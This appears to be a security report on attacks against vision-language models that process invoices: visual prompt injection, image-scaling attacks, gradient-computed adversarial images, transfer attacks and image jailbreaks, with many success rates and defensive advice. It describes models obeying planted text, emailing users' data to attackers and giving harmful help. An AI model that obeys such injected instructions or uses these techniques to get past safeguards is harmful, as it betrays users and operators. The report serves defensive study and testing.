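Li and colleagues, who used smart glasses, found much lower rates at some of the same distances and with some of the same models. At one metre, GPT-4o followed the text in 26% of their cases, compared with 93% of Ling and colleagues' cases. Part of the gap probably comes from how each study defined success. Ling and colleagues counted any output that contained the attacker's target word, so an answer that merely mentioned the sign could count. In their navigation task, Li and colleagues did not count answers that attributed the direction to the sign.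 Ling and colleagues' texts also addressed the assistant by its assigned name, which made models more likely to follow the text in their preliminary test.

People nearby may not notice the text. Li and colleagues tried instructions in languages the user couldn't read, and fluorescent ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light. An operator is more likely to encounter a legible notice that staff see every day and have no reason to question.

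### Text that appears when software shrinks the image

In an image-scaling attack, the hidden instruction becomes legible only after the software shrinks the picture for the model, so someone can inspect the uploaded picture closely and still not see it.

An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 2,480 × 3,508 pixels, so software that prepares images for a VLM often has to shrink them. If it shrinks both sides by a factor of four, each block of 16 pixels becomes one. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. Someone who knows which pixels are kept can control the small image completely while changing about 6% of the large one. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some of them more weight, so they can be exploited in the same way.

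Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several Google products. In the most serious case, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant they had connected to the automation service Zapier and configured to approve every tool call automatically. The hidden text made the assistant email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, which displayed the original image but sent the model the reduced one.

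The security company first had to send each product test patterns to work out how it resized images. With an open-weight model, an attacker can often skip this step because developers usually publish the resizing code and settings with the weights. However, the operator's web interface may also resize the image, and an outsider may not know how.

Trail of Bits showed that the attack is possible but did not measure how often it succeeds. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated 300 textured pictures whose hidden words appear at small sizes. When they reduced the pictures from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels, four hosted models reported hidden text that they had missed at full size in an average of 58.75% of cases. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at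 336.

The last figure should not reassure anyone who runs LLaVA-1.5, which takes 336-pixel images. Going from 512 to 336 pixels shrinks an image by a factor of 1.5, whereas fitting the long side of a scanned A4 page into 336 pixels shrinks it by a factor of more than ten. Zhao and colleagues also trained their picture generator for a reduction to 64 pixels, so the rates at larger sizes don't show how effective pictures made for those sizes could be.

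However, Zhao and colleagues' main rates only measure whether a model could read the hidden words when asked what text it saw. When they placed the pictures on web pages that AI agents were using, the agents took a harmful action in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for pictures made with a simpler method.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking the images, and showing users the exact image that the model receives. An invoice assistant can do both, as long as the limit is high enough to keep small print readable.

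### What a clear question changes

Success rates tend to be highest in tests where the user gives the model no specific task. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested 12 instructions written across ordinary photographs and reported success rates of 73% to 100%. Chen, Tsai and colleagues point out in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) that this test had no competing user task. When they asked six recent models questions about documents, plainly written instructions in the images triggered the attacker's tool call in only 0% to 24% of cases, although attacks adapted to each model succeeded far more often. They suggest that a model with a clear question to answer may treat words in an image as content rather than as instructions.

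Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this with 191 documents, each presented both as typed text and as page images. In each test, the user asked a specific question, and the system prompt stated that commands inside the document had no authority. The planted commands told the model to add a line to its answer, change the answer's format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table gives the commands' success rates for typed text, then for images.

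| Model | Add a line | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 72% → 11% | 99% → 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 98% → 60% | 31% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% → 4% | 62% → 2% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% → 0.6% | 89% → 7% | 4% → 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 72% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 1% → 0% |

Images were safer than typed text in almost every case, and misreading the images can't explain all of the difference. Models often transcribed a command correctly, and even identified it as a command, without carrying it out. They obeyed commands on the same pages more often when the user authorised them. So the models partly distinguish a user's request from words on a page.

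That distinction is not dependable. An operator who tested Qwen3-VL-8B only with added lines would measure a 5% success rate and miss the 78% rate for replaced answers, which matters more to someone reading totals off invoices. A clerk would have noticed the attacker's phrase in this test. But in a further test with ordinary phrases and commands on a separate page, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the attacker's exact phrase in 81% of cases. The rate for added lines also rose to 51%, partly because the commands referred to the user's question. Clerks ask much the same questions about every invoice, so an outsider can guess them.

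Trying several commands also helped the attacker. When an attack counted as successful if any of eight prepared commands worked, images lost most of their advantage over typed text at adding lines to the answer and changing its format. This was true for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini, but not for GPT-5-nano.

Settings that help a model read small print also help it read an attacker's command. Enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels and widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels each raised the success rate of answer-replacement attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B by more than 25 percentage points. The operator can't simply blur every image in response, because at the coarsest setting the model's score on legitimate questions dropped from 48.7 to 42.2 out of 100.

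Some companies run text recognition first and give the language model only the transcript. This can make an attack more likely to succeed, since Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed commands in transcripts far more often than the same commands in page images. But on questions that required two separate pieces of evidence, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 36.7 with images and 59.2 with typed text. Checking whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total is a task of this kind. Several of the other models lost little or nothing with images, so the choice between images and transcripts depends on the model.

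The invoice company can measure its exposure by planting harmless commands in copies of real invoices and asking the questions its clerks ask. The tests should include commands that try to change the total and commands that try to trigger a tool, and the images should be at the resolution the assistant uses in daily work. If no command of a given kind succeeds in 200 independent tests, the true success rate for that kind could still be as high as 1.5%, at a 95% confidence level. The test also can't cover an invoice that contains no command but states a false account number, because a model that ignores every planted command will still repeat that number.

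## What can an attacker do with a copy of the weights?

An attacker can mislead a model with a sentence planted on an invoice because the model can read it. With a copy of the model's weights, the attacker can also calculate wordless changes to an image that lead the model to a chosen answer. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and must either work from the target model's answers or build the image on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

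When a company runs an unmodified open-weight model, an attacker can download the same weights, which the provider of a hosted model would keep private. The copy is useful even if the attack is just ordinary text planted in a document, such as a fake invoice. The attacker can test thousands of sentences on that copy and send only the one that worked, so the failed attempts never appear in the company's logs.

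### How an attacker calculates an image

Suppose the attacker wants the invoice assistant to give a false account number. The weights determine the probability of every possible next token, so the attacker can calculate how close the model is to giving that answer. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, use the standard measure, a loss that in simplified form is:

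L(x′) = −∑ log p(y_i | x′, q, y_<i)

Here x′ is the altered image, q is the user's question and y_i is the i-th token of the answer the attacker wants. The loss is high when that answer is improbable and approaches zero as its probability nears one.

Every step from the pixels to the loss is arithmetic, so software can also calculate the gradient, a list with one number for each colour value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, using the same calculation that developers use to adjust the weights in training.

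The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one small step many times:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(gradient) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and α sets its size. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The plus sign is for an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the correct answer to make that answer unlikely. A targeted attack uses a minus sign instead, to lower the loss on the attacker's chosen answer.

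For example, a pixel might have a red value of 200, which a targeted attack can change by at most 8, in steps of 1. If the gradient for that value is positive, raising the value would make the attacker's answer less likely, so the attack lowers it to 199. Later steps can lower it as far as 192, where the projection stops it.

Changes this small work because there are so many of them. An image for LLaVA-1.5 has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 colour values. Moving each value by ε in the direction that lowers the loss reduces the loss by approximately ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Random noise of the same strength moves about half the values the wrong way, so most of its effect cancels out. If all the gradient's entries were the same size, calculated changes would have about 580 (the square root of 338,688) times the typical effect of random ones.

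### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

An attacker can use the same loss to search for a harmful string of text. But text is made of whole tokens, so the attacker can't adjust it in small steps, such as changing a pixel's red value from 200 to 199. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising token swaps, but has to test each one.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two methods then used to search for text attacks. The tests were puzzles for GPT-2, a small text model, that brute force had already shown to be solvable. The better method solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. A failed text attack was therefore poor evidence that a model was safe.

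In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Henderson and colleagues compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM that represents an image with 32 tokens. Their text attack, also 32 tokens long, needed about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and was generally weaker. They caution that better methods of searching for attack text could narrow the gap.

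### The founding results of 2023

Carlini and colleagues started with images of random noise and calculated changes that made a model produce a chosen offensive phrase. The attack succeeded every time within 500 steps against three open models, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter. They set no limit on how visible the changes could be, but small ones were enough. LLaVA needed roughly a fifth to a third as much change as the other models. The test only checked whether the phrase appeared, so it shows that an attacker can control a few words but is weak evidence of whether the model would help with a harmful task.

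Qi and colleagues looked for a single image that would jailbreak a model for many requests. They optimised the image to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful requests, many of them on other subjects. When each colour value in the image could change by at most 16 out of 255, MiniGPT-4 complied with requests about violence and crime in 80.0% of attempts, compared with 50.1% for an ordinary picture. For disinformation, the rate rose from 48.9% to 58.9%, and to 91.1% with no limit on the changes. Because the model already complied about half the time with an ordinary picture, the increases are more informative than the final rates.

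An employee who can reach the invoice assistant only through its web page could also use this method, by computing a jailbreak image on a copy of the model at home and then uploading the image.

Schlarmann and Hein studied the case where an honest user gives the model an image from someone else. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters, as it captioned photographs. When they changed pixel values by at most 1/255 of their range, which is practically invisible, the model produced a short message telling the user to reset a password in 51.7% of cases and a longer false claim about vaccination in 4.0%. With changes of up to 4/255, the rates rose to 100% and 83.8%.

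In a separate test at the 1-of-255 limit, the targeted attack succeeded in 12% of cases after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000, so a study that runs too few steps can make a model look much safer than it is.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA that were closer to what a thief might want from an office assistant. One aimed to make the model answer every question with exactly the same sentence, which directed the user to a website. Another aimed to make it write a correctly formatted request to email the user's text to the attacker, and a third was a jailbreak. They calculated the images for the first two attacks using a large set of user instructions and tested them on others.

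| Largest change per colour value | Exact sentence | Email request with the user's text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 of 255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 of 255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8 of 255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 16 of 255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 32 of 255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |

Each image designed to make the model output an exact sentence took at most 12 hours to compute on one data-centre graphics processor. The best text attack produced the exact sentence in 13.5% of cases and never produced a working email request, although it had an 82% success rate as a jailbreak.

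The attacker can alter just part of the picture. A patch of 60 × 60 pixels in a fixed position, about 7% of the image, produced the exact sentence in 95% of cases. A logo on an invoice could hold such a patch. When the position varied at random, the patch had to cover about half of the image to produce the sentence in 98% of cases.

Making the model answer consistently as if a false claim were true was harder. Bailey and colleagues tried to make LLaVA answer a range of questions as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. This worked for 85% of questions when they could change the image's pixel values without limit, 40% when each value could change by at most 32 out of 255, and 5% when the limit was 8. A clerk would soon notice if an assistant answered everything with the same sentence, so an attacker would probably prefer to plant a false claim, even though that attack is less reliable.

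### Later studies with weaker effects

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and one of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models, using 500 questions about photographs. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a 255-point scale, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 76.8% and Llama's from 42.8% to 36.2%. With effectively no limit on the changes, LLaVA's accuracy fell to 51.4% and Llama's to 31.4%. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust because its accuracy fell by fewer percentage points.

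The results instead suggest that the attack was weak. Llama lost 10.4 points at a limit of 4 of 255 but only 6.6 at 16 of 255, even though the looser limit allows every change that the tighter one does. Fox and colleagues ran only 5 to 30 steps, whereas Schlarmann and Hein used 500 to cut OpenFlamingo's accuracy on one set of questions from 34.7% to 1.9% at just 1 of 255. Llama's starting accuracy is also doubtful, since Meta reports 75.2% on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompts or image processing caused the gap. This comparison is therefore not a good reason for an operator to choose Llama over LLaVA.

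Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, raise a better objection to the high success rates, that an attack can disturb a model's answer without controlling it. They chose seven target phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a request for a card number. For each phrase, they computed abstract images that pushed a group of two, three or four open VLMs towards it. These images were obviously not photographs, so Liu and Lao used AnyAttack, a separate published model, to turn them into faint noise. They added the noise to seven ordinary images, changing pixel values by at most 16 out of 255, and asked 15 harmless questions about each image.

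This produced 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one for the clean image and one for the altered image. A text comparison counted 66.4% of the answers for altered images as disturbed. An AI judge found some trace of the attacker's content in 50 pairs (0.756%) and the exact phrase in two.

| Model | Pairs | Answer disturbed | Change judged substantial | Any trace of the attacker's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
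| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.8% |

Three of the four models gave a different answer almost every time and the fourth never did, so the overall rate of 66.4% doesn't describe any of them. The comparison was with clean images, so the changed answers also include any that random noise of the same strength would have changed.

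In both exact matches, Qwen2.5-VL-3B included the attacker's web address in its answer. In one, the model should have transcribed a screenshot of program code but described a web browser showing the address. Traces were most common for a scanned shipping bill, at 1.4%. In one case, DeepSeek-VL described that bill as a payment receipt and invented fields for an account number and a bank. This kind of error could be costly for the invoice company even though the attacker didn't get the intended phrase.

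In *VisInject*, the models were given noise that AnyAttack had derived from the attacker's calculated images, not the images themselves, so the results don't show that direct white-box attacks fail. Liu and Lao think this step kept the general theme but lost the exact words. At the same limit of 16/255, Bailey and colleagues calculated the final image on LLaVA itself and got the exact sentence in 99% of cases. The two studies used different models, but the extra step in *VisInject* is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

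BLIP-2's perfect record calls for similar caution. Its Q-Former compresses each image into 32 vectors, and Liu and Lao suggest that designs like this may resist small pixel changes. They also list other possible causes, including AnyAttack itself and halving the image's resolution, but did not run the test that would help distinguish them. MiniGPT-4 also has a Q-Former, and Carlini and colleagues' attacks on it succeeded every time.

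### How much it helps to have the exact model

*Answer It or Not?* (2026) distinguishes transfer across prompts, in which one image works for many questions, from transfer across models. The 2023 images transferred well across prompts but often failed completely across models. Bailey and colleagues tried their exact-sentence images from LLaVA on BLIP-2, and those from BLIP-2 on LLaVA, and none worked. They then calculated one image using LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

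Attacks with less specific goals transfer somewhat better between models. Qi and colleagues measured how often LLaVA gave a toxic continuation of a provocative text. The rate was 9.2% with no attack, 52.3% with an image calculated on LLaVA, and 17.9% or 20.6% with the best images calculated on two other models. Making a model more toxic in general requires less precision than making it print a particular account number. Pixel changes aimed at a specific answer also transferred poorly in Zhu's pet-breed test.

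*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that text jailbreaks can transfer between models because words have much the same meaning in every language model. A calculated image is less likely to transfer because it acts through the vectors inside one model, and other models arrange their vectors differently. In a test on 16 VLMs from one research family, text jailbreaks calculated on two models did transfer to others, with success rates between 0% and 100%. An earlier study by Schaeffer and colleagues had found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between models in this family.

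Weak transfer protects an operator only if the attacker has the wrong model. An operator who runs Qwen3-VL-8B exactly as Alibaba published it is using the same weights that others have downloaded millions of times. The attacker still has to find out or guess which model the operator uses. A wrong guess is a small setback, because the attacker can calculate one image for two popular models, as Bailey and colleagues did, or send several invoices over several months.

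An invoice fraudster may not need calculated pixels. Liu and Lao point out that ordinary text in an image is an easier way to deliver a chosen phrase. Calculated pixels become more attractive when a clerk looks over each invoice, when the model has learned to ignore written commands, or when a filter searches images for suspicious text, since a purely pixel-based attack contains no text to find.

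Most of the strong direct results come from 2023 models. Their exact rates may not hold for a 2026 Qwen or InternVL model, but there is little reason to assume that newer models are immune. Bailey and colleagues note that on a standard test of small-image classifiers, the best accuracy under attack rose only from 65.9% to 70.7% between October 2020 and August 2023. Vision encoders trained to resist such attacks exist, but an operator has to choose one deliberately.

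### When the operator's copy differs from the attacker's

The company may write its own system prompt, fine-tune the model, compress it or process images in its own way. Each of these makes the company's copy different from the one the attacker used to calculate the image.

Not knowing what users will ask about an image hinders an attacker only slightly. The exact-sentence attack on LLaVA worked for 1,000 instructions that Bailey and colleagues had not used to compute the image. Clerks ask a much narrower range of questions, which makes the attacker's job easier. The tests did not include the kind of long system prompt a company might write, so an operator can't infer from them how much one would hinder the attack.

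Fine-tuning a VLM probably doesn't remove its base model's weakness to jailbreak images. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) took images that jailbroke a base VLM and tried them on four kinds of fine-tuned version, in which developers had retrained the language model alone, with the projector, with the vision encoder, or with both. The base model's weaknesses persisted in all four.

Keeping fine-tuned weights private is sensible, but it does not hide the parts that came unchanged from a public file. LLaVA's developers, for example, never changed the vision encoder they took from OpenAI. If a company retrains only LLaVA's language model on its invoice layouts, an attacker still has an exact copy of the encoder and could plausibly use it to attack the company's model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that attacking the encoder alone is highly effective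 and takes much less memory and time than attacking the whole model.

Many operators store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on a cheaper graphics processor. It appears to be an open question whether calculated images still work on VLMs compressed this way. *TREND* (2020) found that fewer attacks transferred to small image classifiers when the classifiers received very coarse images, with only one or two bits per colour value, but that change removes detail from the image and leaves the weights alone. In any case, popular 4-bit versions are public too, so an attacker can download the same compressed file and test images on it before sending them.

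Image processing can do more damage to an attack, because JPEG compression discards fine detail and resizing averages neighbouring pixels. Bailey and colleagues tested their exact-sentence images under JPEG compression and added noise. Images with larger pixel changes withstood the noise better, and patches designed to work in any position withstood high levels of both compression and noise. Those patches contained recognisable shapes and letters, which survive such processing better than fine, noise-like changes do.

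None of the images had been prepared for these defences, but an attacker can account for a known processing step, such as the model's published resizing code, when calculating an image. Uncertainty makes the attack harder. The patches needed to cover only 7% of the image in a fixed position, but about half of it in a random one. A company can add uncertainty by printing and rescanning its invoices, or by cropping and resizing them in a way outsiders don't know. This isn't enough on its own, because an attacker can calculate one image to work across many possible crops and sizes.

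### Open models as stand-ins for hosted ones

Publishing weights also affects people who use hosted models, because an attacker can use open models to craft an image and then try it on a hosted one. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, called CoTTA. It uses three public vision encoders as stand-ins for the hosted model and changes no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255.

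In one test, the hosted models captioned 100 photographs, and the goal of the attack was to make them produce a sentence such as a suggestion to search for a particular website. In the other, they answered 100 science questions, and the goal was to make them reply that none of the options was right.

| Hosted model | Attacker's sentence in the caption | Attacker's answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
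| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

The caption rates exaggerate the attacker's control. An AI judge scored how similar each caption was to the target, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. Since the average score for GPT-4o was only 0.339, many of the successful captions may have been only loosely related to the target. The results for questions are more convincing, with an average of 0.82 for GPT-4o. Three other attacks, including AnyAttack, produced that answer in at most 3% of cases. AnyAttack's poor results here also support the view that it was what weakened the attacks in *VisInject*.

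CoTTA seems to transfer because it relies partly on writing. It adds a faint version of the target text to the photograph, then adjusts the pixels until the open encoders represent the whole image much like a picture of that text. The caption rate for GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54% without the faint text, and to 22% without the comparison to a picture of the text. CoTTA is therefore closer to Zhu's faint lettering than to the image hijacks on LLaVA, and its results fit the explanation that words transfer between models better than patterns in one model's vectors.

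*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes an attack that aims to change which task a model performs without changing the user's question. The researchers computed the attack images on public VLMs by steering the middle layers, where the model combines the question with the picture. In black-box tests, the target model carried out the attacker's task 66.4% of the time, versus an average of about 17% for four earlier methods. The attacker knew the user's exact question in advance. This is unrealistic for a general chatbot but quite realistic for an assistant that clerks ask for the total of every invoice.

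Transfer attacks don't always work this well. *Repeat-After-Me*, by Chen, Tsai and colleagues, used transfer attacks as baselines, and they failed. An update to a hosted model may also stop an old attack image from working, but an image that works on a downloaded model will keep working as long as the operator runs the same file with the same settings.

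## How easily can the model be used for harmful purposes?

At the invoice company, a clerk might jailbreak the model to forge a supplier's letter, or an intruder who has reached the API might do so to get help writing malware. Unlike the sender of a fake invoice, both can see each of the model's answers and try again.

### Why adding vision can weaken refusals

Developers usually build a VLM from a chat model that already refuses many harmful requests, then train it further on questions about images. Nearly all of these examples pair a question with a helpful answer rather than a refusal, so the model can end up answering some harmful requests it previously refused.

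*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss by giving the same text-only requests to chat models and to the VLMs built from them. Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 9.5% of one set of unsafe questions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is based on it, failed to refuse 26.5%. On another set, the rate rose from 0% for Llama 2 to 19.0% for MiniGPT-v2. LLaVA also refused fewer harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so the training seems to have made it more willing to answer in general.

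An automated classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as harmful, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. When Zong and colleagues removed these and retrained the model, its failure rate on the unsafe questions fell from 26.5% to 22.5%. Cleaning the training data therefore only partly restores the model's refusals.

Harmless examples can have the same effect, so this matters to a company that trains its assistant on its own invoices. Many companies would use LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, but neither LoRA nor full retraining is clearly safer. Zong and colleagues found LoRA versions of LLaVA less safe than fully retrained ones. However, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, found the LoRA version slightly safer when harmful images accompanied the requests.

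Images also bypass refusals more directly. Developers of early VLMs had trained the underlying chat models to refuse harmful typed requests, but not harmful requests that included images. Li, Guo and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 750 harmful instructions and got harmful answers to 26.1% of them. Adding a blank image raised the rate to 54.1%, and adding a related harmful image raised it to 68.1%. The rate for Gemini Pro Vision, a hosted model, rose from 0% to 23.3% with a blank image, while GPT-4V's stayed below 8% throughout.

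### The first image jailbreaks

The best-known early attack, FigStep, puts the harmful request into a picture as printed text. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) reported an average success rate of 82.5% on six open VLMs, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were typed. In the internal vectors of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, typed harmful questions formed a separate group from harmless ones, but the two groups overlapped when the questions were in images. This suggests that the models could read the words without recognizing them as a request to refuse.

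The 82.5% average covers requests of very different seriousness. Three of the ten topics were legal, medical and financial advice, which the models often gave even when asked directly. The effect of the attack is clearer in the version of MiniGPT-4 based on Llama 2, whose rate on the other seven topics, such as illegal activity and malware, rose from 5.1% to 76.9%.

Li, Guo and colleagues developed HADES, an attack that combines printed words, a harmful picture and calculated pixels. It succeeded in 90.3% of cases on LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision, a hosted one. At that time, a hosted model could be nearly as easy to jailbreak as an open one.

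### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models resist FigStep better. In *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), Jia, Liao and colleagues reran it and got success rates of 4.2% on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.9% on the open-weight Qwen3-VL-30B and 51.3% on the open-weight GLM-4.1V. But resistance to one attack does not reliably predict resistance to another. On Alibaba's hosted Qwen3-VL-Plus, FigStep succeeded in 13.9% of cases, while MML, an attack that disguises the request as a decoding task, succeeded in 52.2%. MML almost never worked on the older LLaVA-1.5 or DeepSeek-VL2, perhaps because they couldn't do the decoding.

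*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 16 models on 272 harmful requests, each framed in six ways, paired with five kinds of image, and either typed or printed in an image, for a total of 16,320 tests per model. GPT-5 scored the answers, and an attempt counted as successful only if the answer gave substantial help. The table shows ten of the models, with separate columns for the two categories closest to what a dishonest employee or intruder might want.

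| Model | Weights | All requests | Cyber abuse | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 2.2% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 9.0% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open | 19.8% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 30.5% | 39.6% | 38.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 35.8% | 53.3% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Open | 40.6% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | Open | 49.1% | 63.1% | 61.7% |
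| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Closed | 62.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 66.9% | 82.9% | 80.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | Open | 78.4% | 93.1% | 88.1% |

Of the 16 models, those with open weights average about 53% and the rest average 32%, but the differences within each group are much larger than this gap. Qwen3-VL-8B, which a company can run on one graphics card, did better than Gemini 3 Flash and far better than Alibaba's hosted Qwen3-VL-Plus. GPT-5 came first, but it was also the judge, which may have favored it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second without that advantage.

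An average over six framings also understates what a persistent user can achieve. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rates of the most and least effective framings differed by 32 percentage points, so the most effective one must have worked at least 32% of the time, compared with an average of 9%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the difference was 91 points, so the most effective framing must have worked at least 91% of the time.

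The blank-image weakness has largely disappeared. Attempts succeeded 34.8% of the time with no image and 37.0% with a blank one. Images of authorisation documents raised the rate to 47.7%, and images of identity credentials raised it to 45.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such images make a request look legitimate. A company assistant is likely to be given permits, badges and signed approvals in its normal work, and the model cannot check whether they are genuine.

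Printing the instruction in an image no longer helps the attacker on average. Typed instructions succeeded in 50.7% of cases and printed ones in 40.6%. Misread images explain only a small part of the difference.

Open-weight models can also be very good at resisting text jailbreaks. *aiXamine* (2026) gave four Qwen3.5 models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, scores between 98 and 99 out of 100 for this, compared with 98 for Claude 4.5, 90 for GPT-5 and 70 for Gemini 3. The tests contained no images, so they don't show whether these models would resist an image jailbreak.

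### Calculated images against current models

The strongest attacks on older open models used calculated pixel changes, and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) shows that newer models are vulnerable too. The study tested three current open-weight models and two hosted ones on 13 categories of prohibited request. The open-weight models complied with only 5% to 6% of requests typed normally. The table shows the results with a calculated image added.

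| Target | Image calculated on the target | Image calculated on Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.0% | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85.8% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 98.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | Not possible | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not possible | 47.1% |

Comparing 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B with 42% for GPT-5.6 exaggerates the difference in their refusals, because the attacker had only Qwen's weights. The right-hand column is a fairer comparison, since all four targets received images calculated on another model. The hosted models still resisted the attack more often, but it succeeded on them more than twice as often as FigStep did (17.3% on GPT-5.6 and 19.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro).

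These transfer rates are much higher than those in the 2023 studies, partly because Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict how each target would respond and used them to guide the calculation. Training them requires examples of the target's answers to earlier attacks, which a clerk or an intruder with API access can collect.

As with FigStep, some of the prohibited requests were for things like health advice and political lobbying, and the attack succeeded every time in both categories on all three open-weight models. For fraud, it succeeded 57.5% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, 62.8% on InternVL3.5-8B and 96.8% on Gemma-3-12B. For malware, it succeeded only 9.6% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 88.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B. A company worried about a particular kind of misuse should therefore compare the models' success rates in that category before choosing one.

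### Why rates from different studies disagree

Gong and colleagues reported that the FigStep attack succeeded in 84.0% of cases on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and 88.2% on the larger version. Jia and colleagues later got 15.5% with the same attack on LLaVA-1.5. The rate fell because the test had changed, not because the model had improved. Gong and colleagues made five attempts at each question and counted a success if any of them produced a prohibited answer. Jia and colleagues used different questions and required the answer to be harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed.

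In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues examined such choices using eight text attacks, 50 harmful requests and three small open models. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when an AI judge checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 selected answers, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Zong and colleagues also relied on refusal phrases for their main results, so their figures are better evidence that models stopped refusing than that they gave an attacker useful help.

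The number of attempts can even change which of two attacks succeeds more often. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded in 64% of cases with up to 25 attempts, and one that wraps it in a science-fiction story succeeded in 32% with a single attempt. When both had at most five attempts, the story attack succeeded in 66% of cases and the rewriting attack in 16%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole change.

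A user may be able to get harmful answers without a jailbreak technique, just by repeating the same request. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 requests 100 times, with identical wording. After one attempt per request, none had succeeded. After 100, an AI judge had rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. The answers varied because the researchers used Ollama's default randomness setting, which many operators probably leave unchanged. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the exact rate may not apply to newer models, but a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

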